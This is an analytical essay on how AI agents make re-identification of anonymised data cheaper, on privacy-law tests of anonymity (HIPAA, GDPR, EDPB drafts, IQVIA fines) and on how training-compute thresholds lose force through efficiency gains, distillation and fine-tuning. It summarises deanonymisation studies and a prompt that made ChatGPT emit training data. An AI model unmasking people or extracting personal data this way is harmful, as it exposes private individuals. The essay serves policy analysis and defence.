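Lermen and colleagues attribute the change more to lower cost than to greater ability. All their agent experiments together cost less than $2,000. In 2020, an expert would often have said that a determined person could unmask a particular forum user, but now it is worth trying to unmask many more users. This therefore threatens rules that rely on re-identification not being worth the effort more than it threatens rules that rely on re-identification being impossible.

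A study by Wen and Li provides a partial exception. They built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. With web search, the five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Without it, three models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. An investigator may recognise a few people from memory, but not hundreds of strangers in unrelated professions.

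These were people with public careers, so the rates don't apply to the general population. Professors were the easiest to name and actors the hardest, probably because a university post and a list of publications point to one person, while a film credit could belong to anyone in a large cast. Two of the five best configurations used open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers for attempts to unmask people, but it can't monitor someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

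### What happens in a larger crowd

Finding someone among 89,000 accounts is easier than finding them among everyone online. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to such results, in which recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. On that line, recall would be 45% with a million candidates and 27% with a hundred million.

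Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give good reasons to distrust such lines. They study κ, the share of people in a population of *n* whom an attacker matches correctly. If four people share all the details that the attacker knows, a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. Each group of lookalikes therefore yields one correct match on average, whatever its size, and κ is the number of groups divided by *n*. If a random person has combination *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected value is

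κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n],

where the bracket is the chance that at least one of the *n* people has that combination.

Nobody knows all these probabilities. Rocher and colleagues assume that they follow a flexible statistical pattern called a Pitman–Yor process, which has only two parameters. The formula becomes

κ(n) = (1/(nd)) × [Γ(1+α) Γ(n+d+α) / (Γ(d+α) Γ(n+α)) − α].

Γ is the factorial function extended to fractions, α is larger when there is more variety among people, and *d* is larger when more of that variety consists of rare combinations. A researcher fits α and *d* to results from small groups, then calculates κ for a bigger one.

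In their example, a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. For 10,000 people, a straight line like the one above would predict 61%, but the scaling law predicts about 21%. The share falls below the straight line because once nearly every combination is taken, a new person almost always shares one with someone already in the group. A population with 2,150 equally common combinations would give almost the same figures (98%, 80% and 21%).

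Techniques differ greatly in how soon their accuracy falls as the population grows. Recognising authors by their writing style worked well in small groups, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. For one face recognition system, the scaling law predicts that a single photograph would be enough to pick out 62% of all the people in the world. For techniques based on machine learning, the law's forecasts were typically off by 10 percentage points when the population was ten times larger than the test and by 18 when it was a hundred times larger. Lermen and colleagues' attack relies more on what people say than on how they write, so it may lose accuracy more slowly than the style-matching techniques. But their figure of 27% is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates from 89,000 accounts to a hundred million, more than a thousandfold increase.

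### Clinical notes

Scientists and forum users leave public information about themselves that a search engine can find. Most patients leave less, and hospitals use software to remove identifiers from patients' notes before sharing them. So far, language models have helped hospitals de-identify these notes more than they have helped others re-identify the patients.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with two purpose-built tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The best model removed 96% of them, while the two tools removed 76% and 80%. To keep the comparison even, the researchers ran the weaker tool without the list of each patient's known details that it normally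 uses. Many of the hardest identifiers made sense only locally, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or a four-digit pager number. When the researchers described these categories in the model's instructions, the number of such identifiers it missed fell from 61 to 13.

The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers. The 49 came from the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, so the other 365 may include some mistakes. Still, researchers usually score de-identification tools against human annotations, and if those annotations are incomplete, the tools have missed more identifiers than the scores count.

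Even the best model left about two identifiers per note. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reduced such misses by running 13 detectors, some of them language models, and replacing whatever any of them flagged. In 400 German discharge letters, this method missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also flagged 13% of the harmless words.

They then attacked the result by having software guess who a message was about from the words around the missing name, using a collection of e-mails from the energy company Enron. The software ranked the right person first for 72% of queries on the original text. After replacement, this fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the software had first trained on labelled examples. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time. When they replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of original names left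 in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack succeeded five times as often. In an essay with the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, replacing the identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe".

The evidence for this is strong on overlooked names but weaker on whether someone could still recognise the patient. The researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified, and they left the dates in. The letters were also hard to link. Linking succeeded less than 3% of the time before any replacement, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rate afterwards is due more to the letters than to the protection.

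None of their attackers could search the web. Wen and Li masked the names in 143 of their artificial interviews that at least one model had already identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. A job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even when the text contains no names. Patients can be identified this way too. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital discharge records that contained no names or addresses. Researchers used news reports about 81 named patients to pick out 35 of their records.

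### Brain scans

Brain images are protected mostly because there is little to compare them with. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) asked specialists whether each of 34 kinds of data could show that two scans came from the same person, and whether it could lead to that person's name. The specialists rated only unaltered structural scans, which include the face, as identifiable. They rated 20 kinds as distinctive but hard to connect to a name, and 13 as unlikely to reveal anyone. Pernet and colleagues conclude that researchers could share between 38% and 67% of these kinds with minimal restrictions, depending on whether ten borderline kinds are added to the 13 safest.

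The pattern of connections in a brain is distinctive enough to show that scans from two studies belong to the same volunteer. But there is no large public collection of brain scans with names attached, so an attacker who matches the scans still doesn't know whose they are. The assumption that re-identification is infeasible therefore depends on a lack of data rather than on the limits of software. If such a collection leaked, many of the distinctive scans could immediately become traceable, and Pernet and colleagues say that the ratings may need periodic revision.

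The ratings are also opinions, settled by groups of seven, four and five people. The raters are mostly researchers who work with brain images and benefit from sharing them. They considered images alone, but real datasets usually also include age, sex and clinical details. For faces, there is experimental evidence. Pernet and colleagues report that free software matched up to 59% of 182 volunteers to their intact scans, compared with 92% to 98% for commercial systems. An attacker who has lost access to Microsoft's service can therefore still use free software, which is less accurate but which no company can withdraw.

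### Better defences and old data

Before releasing data, its holder can use the same models an attacker would. A hospital can use them to find identifiers that older tools miss, and can attack its own file to see which patients the model can identify. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to mark phrases that reveal people's identities. Deleting those phrases removed 2.6% of the text and cut the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 35%, while masking names reduced it only to 62%. However, researchers sometimes need the deleted phrases.

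Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy reduced its success rate further, to 22%. This safeguard works only when a company runs the model for other people, since an attacker with an open-weight model can leave the instruction out. It is also incomplete, because in 37% of the cases where a model declined to name anyone, the person's name had already appeared in its search results.

These defenses help only with data that nobody has released yet. A hospital can run 13 detectors over a file it published in 2015, but that cleans only its own copy. The Internet Archive had saved the page for Anthropic's interviews by 7 December 2025, three days after the release, so even prompt removal might not have recovered every copy. The defender also has to stop testing at some point and publish. Models in 2030 may be able to re-identify people in a file that withstood every model of 2026, and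 they will also be able to draw on whatever those people and their colleagues have put online in the meantime.

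## How privacy law defines anonymous data and tries to keep the definition current

Once data count as anonymous in law, the holder can usually keep them forever, sell them or put them to a new use without asking anyone. If a new tool makes it possible to identify the people in an old file, whether the file's legal status also changes depends on the test the law uses. HIPAA has both a fixed test and a moving test, and a hospital can choose which to use.

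### HIPAA's two methods

The fixed test, the list of 18 identifiers, is called Safe Harbor. The hospital deletes these identifiers for patients and for their relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and "comparable images", dates more precise than a year, and exact ages over 89. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

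The US health department published the list in 2000 and has barely changed it. One item stays current because hospitals must apply the 20,000 rule with current census figures. The last item is looser than the rest and covers any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The department's 2012 guidance gives the example of a patient whose recorded occupation is president of a state university. A clerk would notice that, but is much less likely to notice that an ordinary job, a hobby and the year of a house move together point to one person. It is unclear whether the item covers such combinations.

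The test that can change over time is called Expert Determination. A person with experience of statistical methods must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. The health department has never put a number on "very small", and it doesn't require experts to hold any particular degree.

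An expert can be more lenient or stricter than the Safe Harbor list. For example, researchers studying how flu spreads through a city need admission dates, which Safe Harbor requires removing. An expert might let a university have those dates if it keeps the file on a locked server. The same expert might delete a very rare diagnosis that Safe Harbor allows. However, the hospital chooses the expert and has to pay for the judgment.

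HIPAA doesn't require these determinations to expire. The 2012 guidance notes that some experts nevertheless limit them to a set period, based on how they expect computing power and the availability of other data to change. This is the closest American health law comes to planning for better attacks. But under the guidance, data already released do not automatically stop counting as de-identified when the period ends. The hospital needs a new determination only for future releases. A company that received a file in 2022 under a three-year certificate can therefore keep using it in 2026, so the expiry date mainly benefits patients whose data are released later.

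### Europe's moving test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines anonymous data by whether people can be identified from it, not by a list of details to delete. Under Recital 26, a passage in its preamble, the test includes any "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the holder or anyone else. The test also takes into account the technology available "at the time of the processing" and technological developments. Storing data counts as processing under European law, so whether a file is anonymous remains an open question for as long as somebody keeps it.

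In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint committee of Europe's national privacy regulators, compared data that a company keeps for a month with data it keeps for ten years. It said that a company keeping data for ten years should consider whether someone might be able to identify people from it in the ninth year. The Working Party's 2014 opinion on anonymisation told data holders to ask whether anyone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. It also told them to reassess the risks regularly rather than treat anonymisation as a one-off exercise.

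Courts then had to decide whose means of identification count. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The government could not tell who was behind an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal ways of getting the missing information, for example by going to the authorities after a cyberattack. The court added that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

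In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the court further examined how the status of data can differ between holders. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The court held that such comments are not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no reasonable way to find out who wrote them, they could be anonymous for Deloitte and personal for the agency. The agency still lost on its duty to inform people. The comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them, so it should have told the shareholders and creditors who would receive them.

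A file's legal status can now differ between recipients and change for each at a different time. If one recipient buys a second dataset or a better model, the file may become personal data for that recipient but stay anonymous for a less capable one.

Cheap AI agents narrow these differences. In the earlier case *OC v Commission*, the court judged a press release by what investigative journalists could find out, because it was meant for journalists, whose research skills exceed the average person's. Now that agents can do much of an investigator's work for a few dollars per profile, a company that shares data with ordinary customers can no longer safely assume that they lack a journalist's abilities.

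### The Board's draft guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, adopted a draft update of the 2014 opinion on 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even if nobody learns their names. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, the only person doing both is identifiable. The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality, and the EDPB gives no number for that either.

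Three criteria turn this into something a holder can test:

- *No Record Isolation*: the data contain no combination of values that belongs to only one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can connect a record with information about the same person from elsewhere. Data are likely to pass if no one has recorded the same or related facts in another place.
- *No Inference*: nobody can use the data to conclude something specific and meaningful about a person.

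An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and could not have been drawn from general knowledge alone, without the data. Suppose a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often default, and then turns down a new applicant who has them. The decision harms the applicant, but the applicant was never in the records, so the records can still count as anonymous.

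The invented hospital table with *k* = 2 shows how these criteria differ from k-anonymity. The two men have identical rows, so neither is isolated, but their shared HIV diagnosis means the table fails No Inference. The draft counts every value about a person as part of the record, so the two women's different diagnoses make their rows unique, and the table also fails No Record Isolation. It still satisfies k-anonymity, which applies only to the fields that an attacker might already know.

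Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If data fail one, the holder must examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person, because failing a criterion does not by itself make data personal. For example, Ruth Hale's row is unique, but an attacker cannot tell from that alone which of the two women's rows is hers.

A holder can run these tests in two ways. Under the contextual approach, the holder considers what each person who might get the data could do with it. This is the legal standard, but it is easy to get wrong because the holder may not know what other datasets a recipient has. Under the simplified approach, the holder ignores differences between recipients and assumes that if an attack is possible, someone will be able to carry it out. The holder will therefore treat some anonymous data as personal. The EDPB offers this approach as a voluntary precaution.

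The draft is stricter on several points than data holders might expect. Under the draft, they should be wary of arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in a file, because motives are hard to prove and they change. A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and even a legal prohibition may not count if there is evidence that the people it binds are likely to ignore it. A recipient who lacks the skill to attack the data could hire someone who has it, and then the hired person's methods count as well.

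The strictest rule is that a dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise the holder must treat all of it as personal data, unless it handles the identifiable records separately. A dataset of one senator and 9,999 little-known people therefore stops being anonymous as a whole once identifying the senator becomes worth the effort, although the others may still be safe.

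An attack has to produce results that the attacker can rely on. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets one right, but can only guess which one. This does not count as identification. By this standard, the Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables is weaker evidence than it looks, while the confidence scores in Lermen and colleagues' attack avoid the problem.

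### How far ahead a holder has to look

The draft lists "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" among the factors that decide whether data are anonymous. Some of these developments were easy to foresee in July 2026. The EDPB observes that most documented attacks already run on ordinary hardware, and that time and cost would not generally prevent anyone from using them. It expects AI, "especially agentic AI", to make the attacks even cheaper and to speed up the search for additional information across public sources.

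Its answer is that holders using the contextual approach should build in "adequate safety margins" as far as they can, but they choose the size of the margin. If attack costs halve every year, as in the first section's example, even a tenfold margin lasts a little over three years. That is useful for a file the holder will delete in two years, but much less so for one posted on the open web, where somebody may keep a copy for decades. The Working Party's comparison of one month with ten years was more demanding in this respect, because it tied the forecast to how long the data would exist.

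Paragraph 35 covers forecasts that turn out wrong. The likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time, as methods improve and more information becomes available. If that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data "should again be considered personal", and the holder is responsible for what it does with them from then on. A university whose anonymous health data become personal in this way needs a legal basis for keeping them, a specific exemption because they concern health, and proper security, even if it has not opened the file for years.

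This only partly prevents silent erosion. Data legally stops being anonymous when the assumption behind the label fails, but nobody is required to check whether it has failed. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment "good practice", to be done "wherever possible and as appropriate", and sets no interval. It mentions one kind of event that may lead to a new assessment, a security incident that exposes information on which the anonymity depended. Another company's release of a better language model is not such an incident for the hospital.

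Footnote 3 further weakens the prompt to reassess. Holders who assessed a dataset as anonymous under the 2014 opinion, before the new guidelines came out, are "not expected to conduct a new assessment", though the footnote again recommends periodic review as good practice.

There are sensible reasons for such a footnote. The 2014 opinion is twelve years old, thousands of organisations have relied on it, and re-testing every dataset because regulators have reworded their criteria would be expensive. Many holders have also deleted the original data, which makes some tests harder. On this reading, the footnote excuses their use of the old criteria, but paragraph 35 still applies if attacks have improved since.

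The oldest datasets are the most likely to have become identifiable, yet a busy compliance officer will read the footnote as permission to leave them alone. The footnote also fits poorly with the 2014 opinion, under which holders should reassess the risk regularly. The exemption is therefore most useful to holders who followed only the part about testing once. A hospital that cleared a file in 2015 and has not checked it since may be breaking the GDPR while following the footnote.

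The draft could still change. The EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026 and often takes many months to turn comments into a final text, so for now holders are working with a version that the regulators treat as provisional.

### A million Italian patients

On 23 September 2026 the Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, fined a subsidiary of the health data company IQVIA 7 million euros over a database that the company had described as anonymous. The database held information on about a million patients of 800 family doctors, and IQVIA used it for studies, including some that drug companies commissioned.

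Few patients probably knew how IQVIA got their records. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), the company paid for each doctor's practice software, and in exchange an add-on in that software extracted patient records and sent them to IQVIA.

According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), each patient kept the same code over the years, and the code was linked to their year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. The Garante, the Italian DPA, found that this made it possible to single out patients, and potentially to re-identify them, with reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, which would not be anonymous under any definition.

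Because the data were personal, IQVIA had been breaking several rules that it thought did not apply. It had no proper legal basis for using health data, had not adequately informed patients, and had set no appropriate limit on how long it would keep the records. The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to fix these violations if it wants to keep using the data, or to have the doctors anonymise the records themselves. IQVIA can still challenge the decision in court.

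The case shows how long a wrong label can last when the data holder is the one who applies it. Better technology did not make this label wrong. A persistent code attached to years of medical history would not have counted as anonymous under the 2014 opinion, and Narayanan and Shmatikov had shown in 2008 how easily long individual histories stand out. According to Rijo, the doctors stopped sending data in 2023, but IQVIA still used the database, to a lesser extent, for existing and new studies. Inspectors came in April 2025, and the decision followed seventeen months later. If it takes that long to deal with data that were identifiable from the start, a regulator is unlikely to notice promptly when a properly anonymized dataset becomes identifiable.

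France had fined another IQVIA subsidiary 5 million euros four months earlier. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) concerns two databases that the French regulator had authorised, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies. IQVIA relied on the SRB judgment to argue that the data were anonymous. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data*, report that the regulator rejected this argument because each patient had a unique code, the records were detailed, and they could be combined with other data. Replacing names with codes that someone else can reverse therefore does not make data anonymous if the rest of the record is detailed enough to identify the patient.

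### The proposal to rewrite the definition

The European Commission has tried to make it easier for companies to hold data outside the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws meant to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data so that information was not personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

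The Commission presented this as putting the court's case law into the statute. But the second half conflicts with how the EDPB reads SRB. Under the EDPB's draft, if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for that recipient and indirectly for the company too.

A firm might collect forum posts without usernames, with no interest in who wrote them, and sell them to a data broker that runs AI agents. On the EDPB's reading, the firm must comply with the GDPR before it sells. Under the Commission's wording, the firm could say that it had no means of identifying anyone, and the duties would begin with the broker. The less an organisation knew about current attacks, the more easily it could argue that it wasn't likely to use them. This is a weakness in a moving test, which is meant to keep up with what attackers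 can do.

The amendment had some merit. Under the broad reading, a small laboratory may have to treat coded samples as personal data because of what another organisation could do with them, and the laboratory can't easily find out what that is.

For now, the member states have rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or similar substitutes. The Commission's change could still be adopted, because the Council has yet to negotiate the text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the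 advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The same test applies to AI models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can look up a person's record in it as they could in a table. In 2024 Hamburg's privacy regulator argued on roughly these grounds that a language model does not store personal data. Yet models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including names and contact details.

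In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the Board said that regulators have to judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain the data through a query, intentionally or not. Regulators have to take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used.

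The Board's view is that the GDPR doesn't apply to the later operation of an anonymous model, even if the company trained it on data collected unlawfully, as long as the operation involves no other personal data. The unlawful collection then has no effect on the model's later use. Developers therefore have a good reason to want their models classified as anonymous and little reason to keep questioning the classification.

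To support a claim that its model is anonymous, a developer can show how it selected and cleaned the training data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how the model held up against known attacks. Only the attack tests measure what an attacker can extract, and they don't cover attacks no one has thought of yet. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever made it break off and emit pieces of its training data at about 150 times the normal rate. The model had not changed, so a test report from the week before the discovery would have understated how much personal data it contained, even though the results for the attacks tested would have been accurate.

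The 2026 draft covers such cases under its No Inference criterion. A model fails the criterion if someone can prompt it with a few facts about a person and get new ones that are specific and meaningful in the sense described above. This probably makes anonymity harder to claim as users get better at prompting and as agents learn to try thousands of prompts on their own.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a new attack by blocking a prompt or withdrawing the model. If the developer has published the weights, every user has a copy, and the discovery of a new attack may turn all those copies into personal data at once. Many of the people holding them will not know this has happened. They also cannot simply delete one person's record, because it is spread across the model's parameters.

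### A rule that disregards anonymisation

A 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The rule applies even if a company has anonymised, de-identified or encrypted the data. The reason, according to the presidential order behind the rule, is that advances in technology, combined with the large datasets these governments already hold, increasingly allow them to re-identify people.

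The rule instead applies according to the amount of data, covering genomic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. A hospital can de-identify a file on 50,000 patients under HIPAA and then use it for almost any purpose inside the United States, but it may not sell the file to a Chinese data broker. Some other arrangements, such as hiring a contractor, remain legal if the company meets security requirements. Masking and similar techniques can help meet those requirements, so anonymisation is still useful as a safeguard, but it no longer exempts the data from the rule.

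This removes the assumption that re-identification is infeasible, so improvements in language models cannot make the rule out of date in that respect. But the rule also restricts data that really are anonymous, and harmless research that uses them. The Justice Department could accept this more easily than a health regulator, because it was worried about a few foreign governments with large resources. A rule that treated every de-identified file as personal data, whoever the recipient was, would stop much of the medical research that HIPAA's exemption exists to allow. The rule's numerical limits are also fixed tests. A set of detailed location histories for 900 devices falls below the limit, although four known points are enough to single out most people in such data.

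### Who has to check, and what happens to the copies

A test that depends on current technology lets a regulator challenge an outdated claim that data is anonymous without waiting for a new law. The Garante could examine IQVIA's database as it stood and ask whether someone could identify the people in it. An American regulator reviewing a file that had met the Safe Harbor standard would mostly have to ask whether the hospital had deleted the required fields.

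The holder does the checking and also has the most to lose from a bad result. European law puts some pressure on holders to look. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, but a company that should have realised it was breaking the law can't escape a fine by saying it didn't. A hospital would have a weak excuse if it ignored a widely reported attack on files just like its own, and a much better one if its data became identifiable through an obscure combination of sources. American hospitals have less to worry about because official guidance gives "actual knowledge" a narrow meaning.

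Even a conscientious holder may struggle to help the people concerned. If a hospital discovered that its 2015 file had become personal data again, it would normally have to tell the patients, but it might have deleted their names years ago. The GDPR does not require holders to re-identify people just to comply with it, and doing so would create the danger that anonymisation was meant to avoid. Many patients would therefore never learn that their records had changed status.

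Under the GDPR, a holder who erases someone's data must tell each recipient it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing them that the person wants the copies deleted. Both duties depend on the holder having a reason to erase, such as a request from the person, and on somebody knowing where the copies are. A university that shared brain scans with ten laboratories under signed agreements can ask all ten to delete the files. If it let anyone download the scans without registering, it can take down the page, but it has no list of people to contact.

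## Why a fixed amount of training computation stops measuring risk

The strictest rules for AI models also rest on a fixed test, usually a single threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States measure this in FLOP (floating-point operations), the additions and multiplications that computers perform while adjusting the model. Developers who exceed a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP have extra duties. The infeasibility assumption is that nobody can build a seriously dangerous model with less computation.

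### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can work out the number before training starts. For most language models, a good approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the values that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta must have known both figures roughly when it planned the run. At that stage nobody can test what a model is able to do, because there is no model yet.

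*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists other advantages. Cloud companies and other outsiders can check the amount of computation without seeing the developer's code. Large amounts are also expensive, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. The European Commission estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions.

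The amount of training computation has also tracked ability fairly well. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more computation were better at predicting text. More computation also tends to raise a model's average score over many tasks. But it predicts performance on any single task poorly, which is a problem for a safety rule because the concern is often one skill, such as helping someone make a weapon.

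### The thresholds

| Rule | Training computation | Further condition for the strictest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | none | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 FLOP | developer's annual revenue above $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 FLOP | developer's annual revenue above $500 million | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
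| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 FLOP | none | revoked in January 2025 |

The EU law is mostly known for classifying AI systems by use, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

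The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order, but California and New York kept the figure and added the revenue test. In California, a smaller company that trains a model above that figure still has some duties, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. This spares start-ups, but a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. Neither state's law covers a rich company whose model took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, regardless of what the model can do.

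### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, for example by choosing better training data or changing the model's design. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that needs *C0* at the start needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

after *t* years. This is the falling cost curve from the first section with a different base. If *g* is 3, the requirement halves every seven and a half months or so.

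The table shows what happens to an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP at the start.

| Years | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, after three years a developer can produce the ability with one twenty-seventh of the computation that triggers the EU's strictest duties. If *g* is 10, training the model would by then take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

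*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to 60. They differ so much partly because they measure different things. The low figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analyzed the same 231 models in 2024 and found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. The high figure comes from Aaron Scher, who measured in 2025 how quickly developers match a benchmark score that another developer has already reached. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first, because a latecomer can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs.

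For a safety threshold, the speed of catching up matters more, because a regulator wants to know when a developer below the threshold can reproduce a dangerous ability that the largest models already have. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The computation needed to reproduce it falls to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about two years if *g* is 3, after one year if *g* is 10, and in less than seven months if *g* is 60.

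The factor of 60 a year probably can't hold for long. After three years at that rate, a single data-centre chip would need only about 32 hours to train a model that once took 10^25 FLOP, which is hard to believe. Benchmark scores also overstate progress when developers train for the benchmark. But a regulator who plans on a factor of 3 because it is the most familiar estimate may be relying on a measure of text prediction, when the concern is what models can do.

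Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and he considers a compute threshold central to such a policy. He concedes that the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a large model, called the teacher, answers a great many prompts, and a developer trains a small model, called the student, to give the same answers. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. For example, training the teacher might take 2 × 10^26 FLOP and training the student 5 × 10^23, which is 400 times less. The teacher would be above every threshold in the table and the student below all of them, although the student may have inherited much of what made the teacher worth regulating.

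The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but it is unclear how much of the teacher's computation this includes. Erben and colleagues propose counting an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their examples include a teacher that supplies detailed feedback while the student trains. Read literally, neither condition covers the teacher's own original training, so the student in the example would stay far below the threshold.

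Counting the teacher's whole training run toward the small model's total would go too far. The web is full of text written by large models, so anyone who trained a small model on it could have 10^26 FLOP added to their total without knowing. Before the EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already listed distillation, efficiency gains and reinforcement learning among the things undermining the threshold.

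### Cheap further training

Most training computation goes into a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Further training on a smaller set of examples or tasks can add a lot of ability with little computation. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved 45% of a set of school mathematics problems, then 68% after further training that took about 2% of the original computation. Researchers had previously needed models of about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%.

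School mathematics is a narrow test, and small models that do well on it still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones. A broader example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of R1's computation on further training, and the model's reasoning improved by more than that share would suggest. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they would probably not have expected developers to move so much computation to this stage.

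To save paperwork, their own proposal would let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if these add up to less than 20% of the total computation, unless the regulator asks about them. This is a weakness because R1 suggests that a fifth of the computation can be the most important part.

The Commission's guidelines have a similar gap for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses another tenth of that to make it better at finding security flaws in software. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold, and the firm doesn't count as the developer of a new model because it used less than a third of the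 original computation. The rule does spare thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes from paperwork they could not handle.

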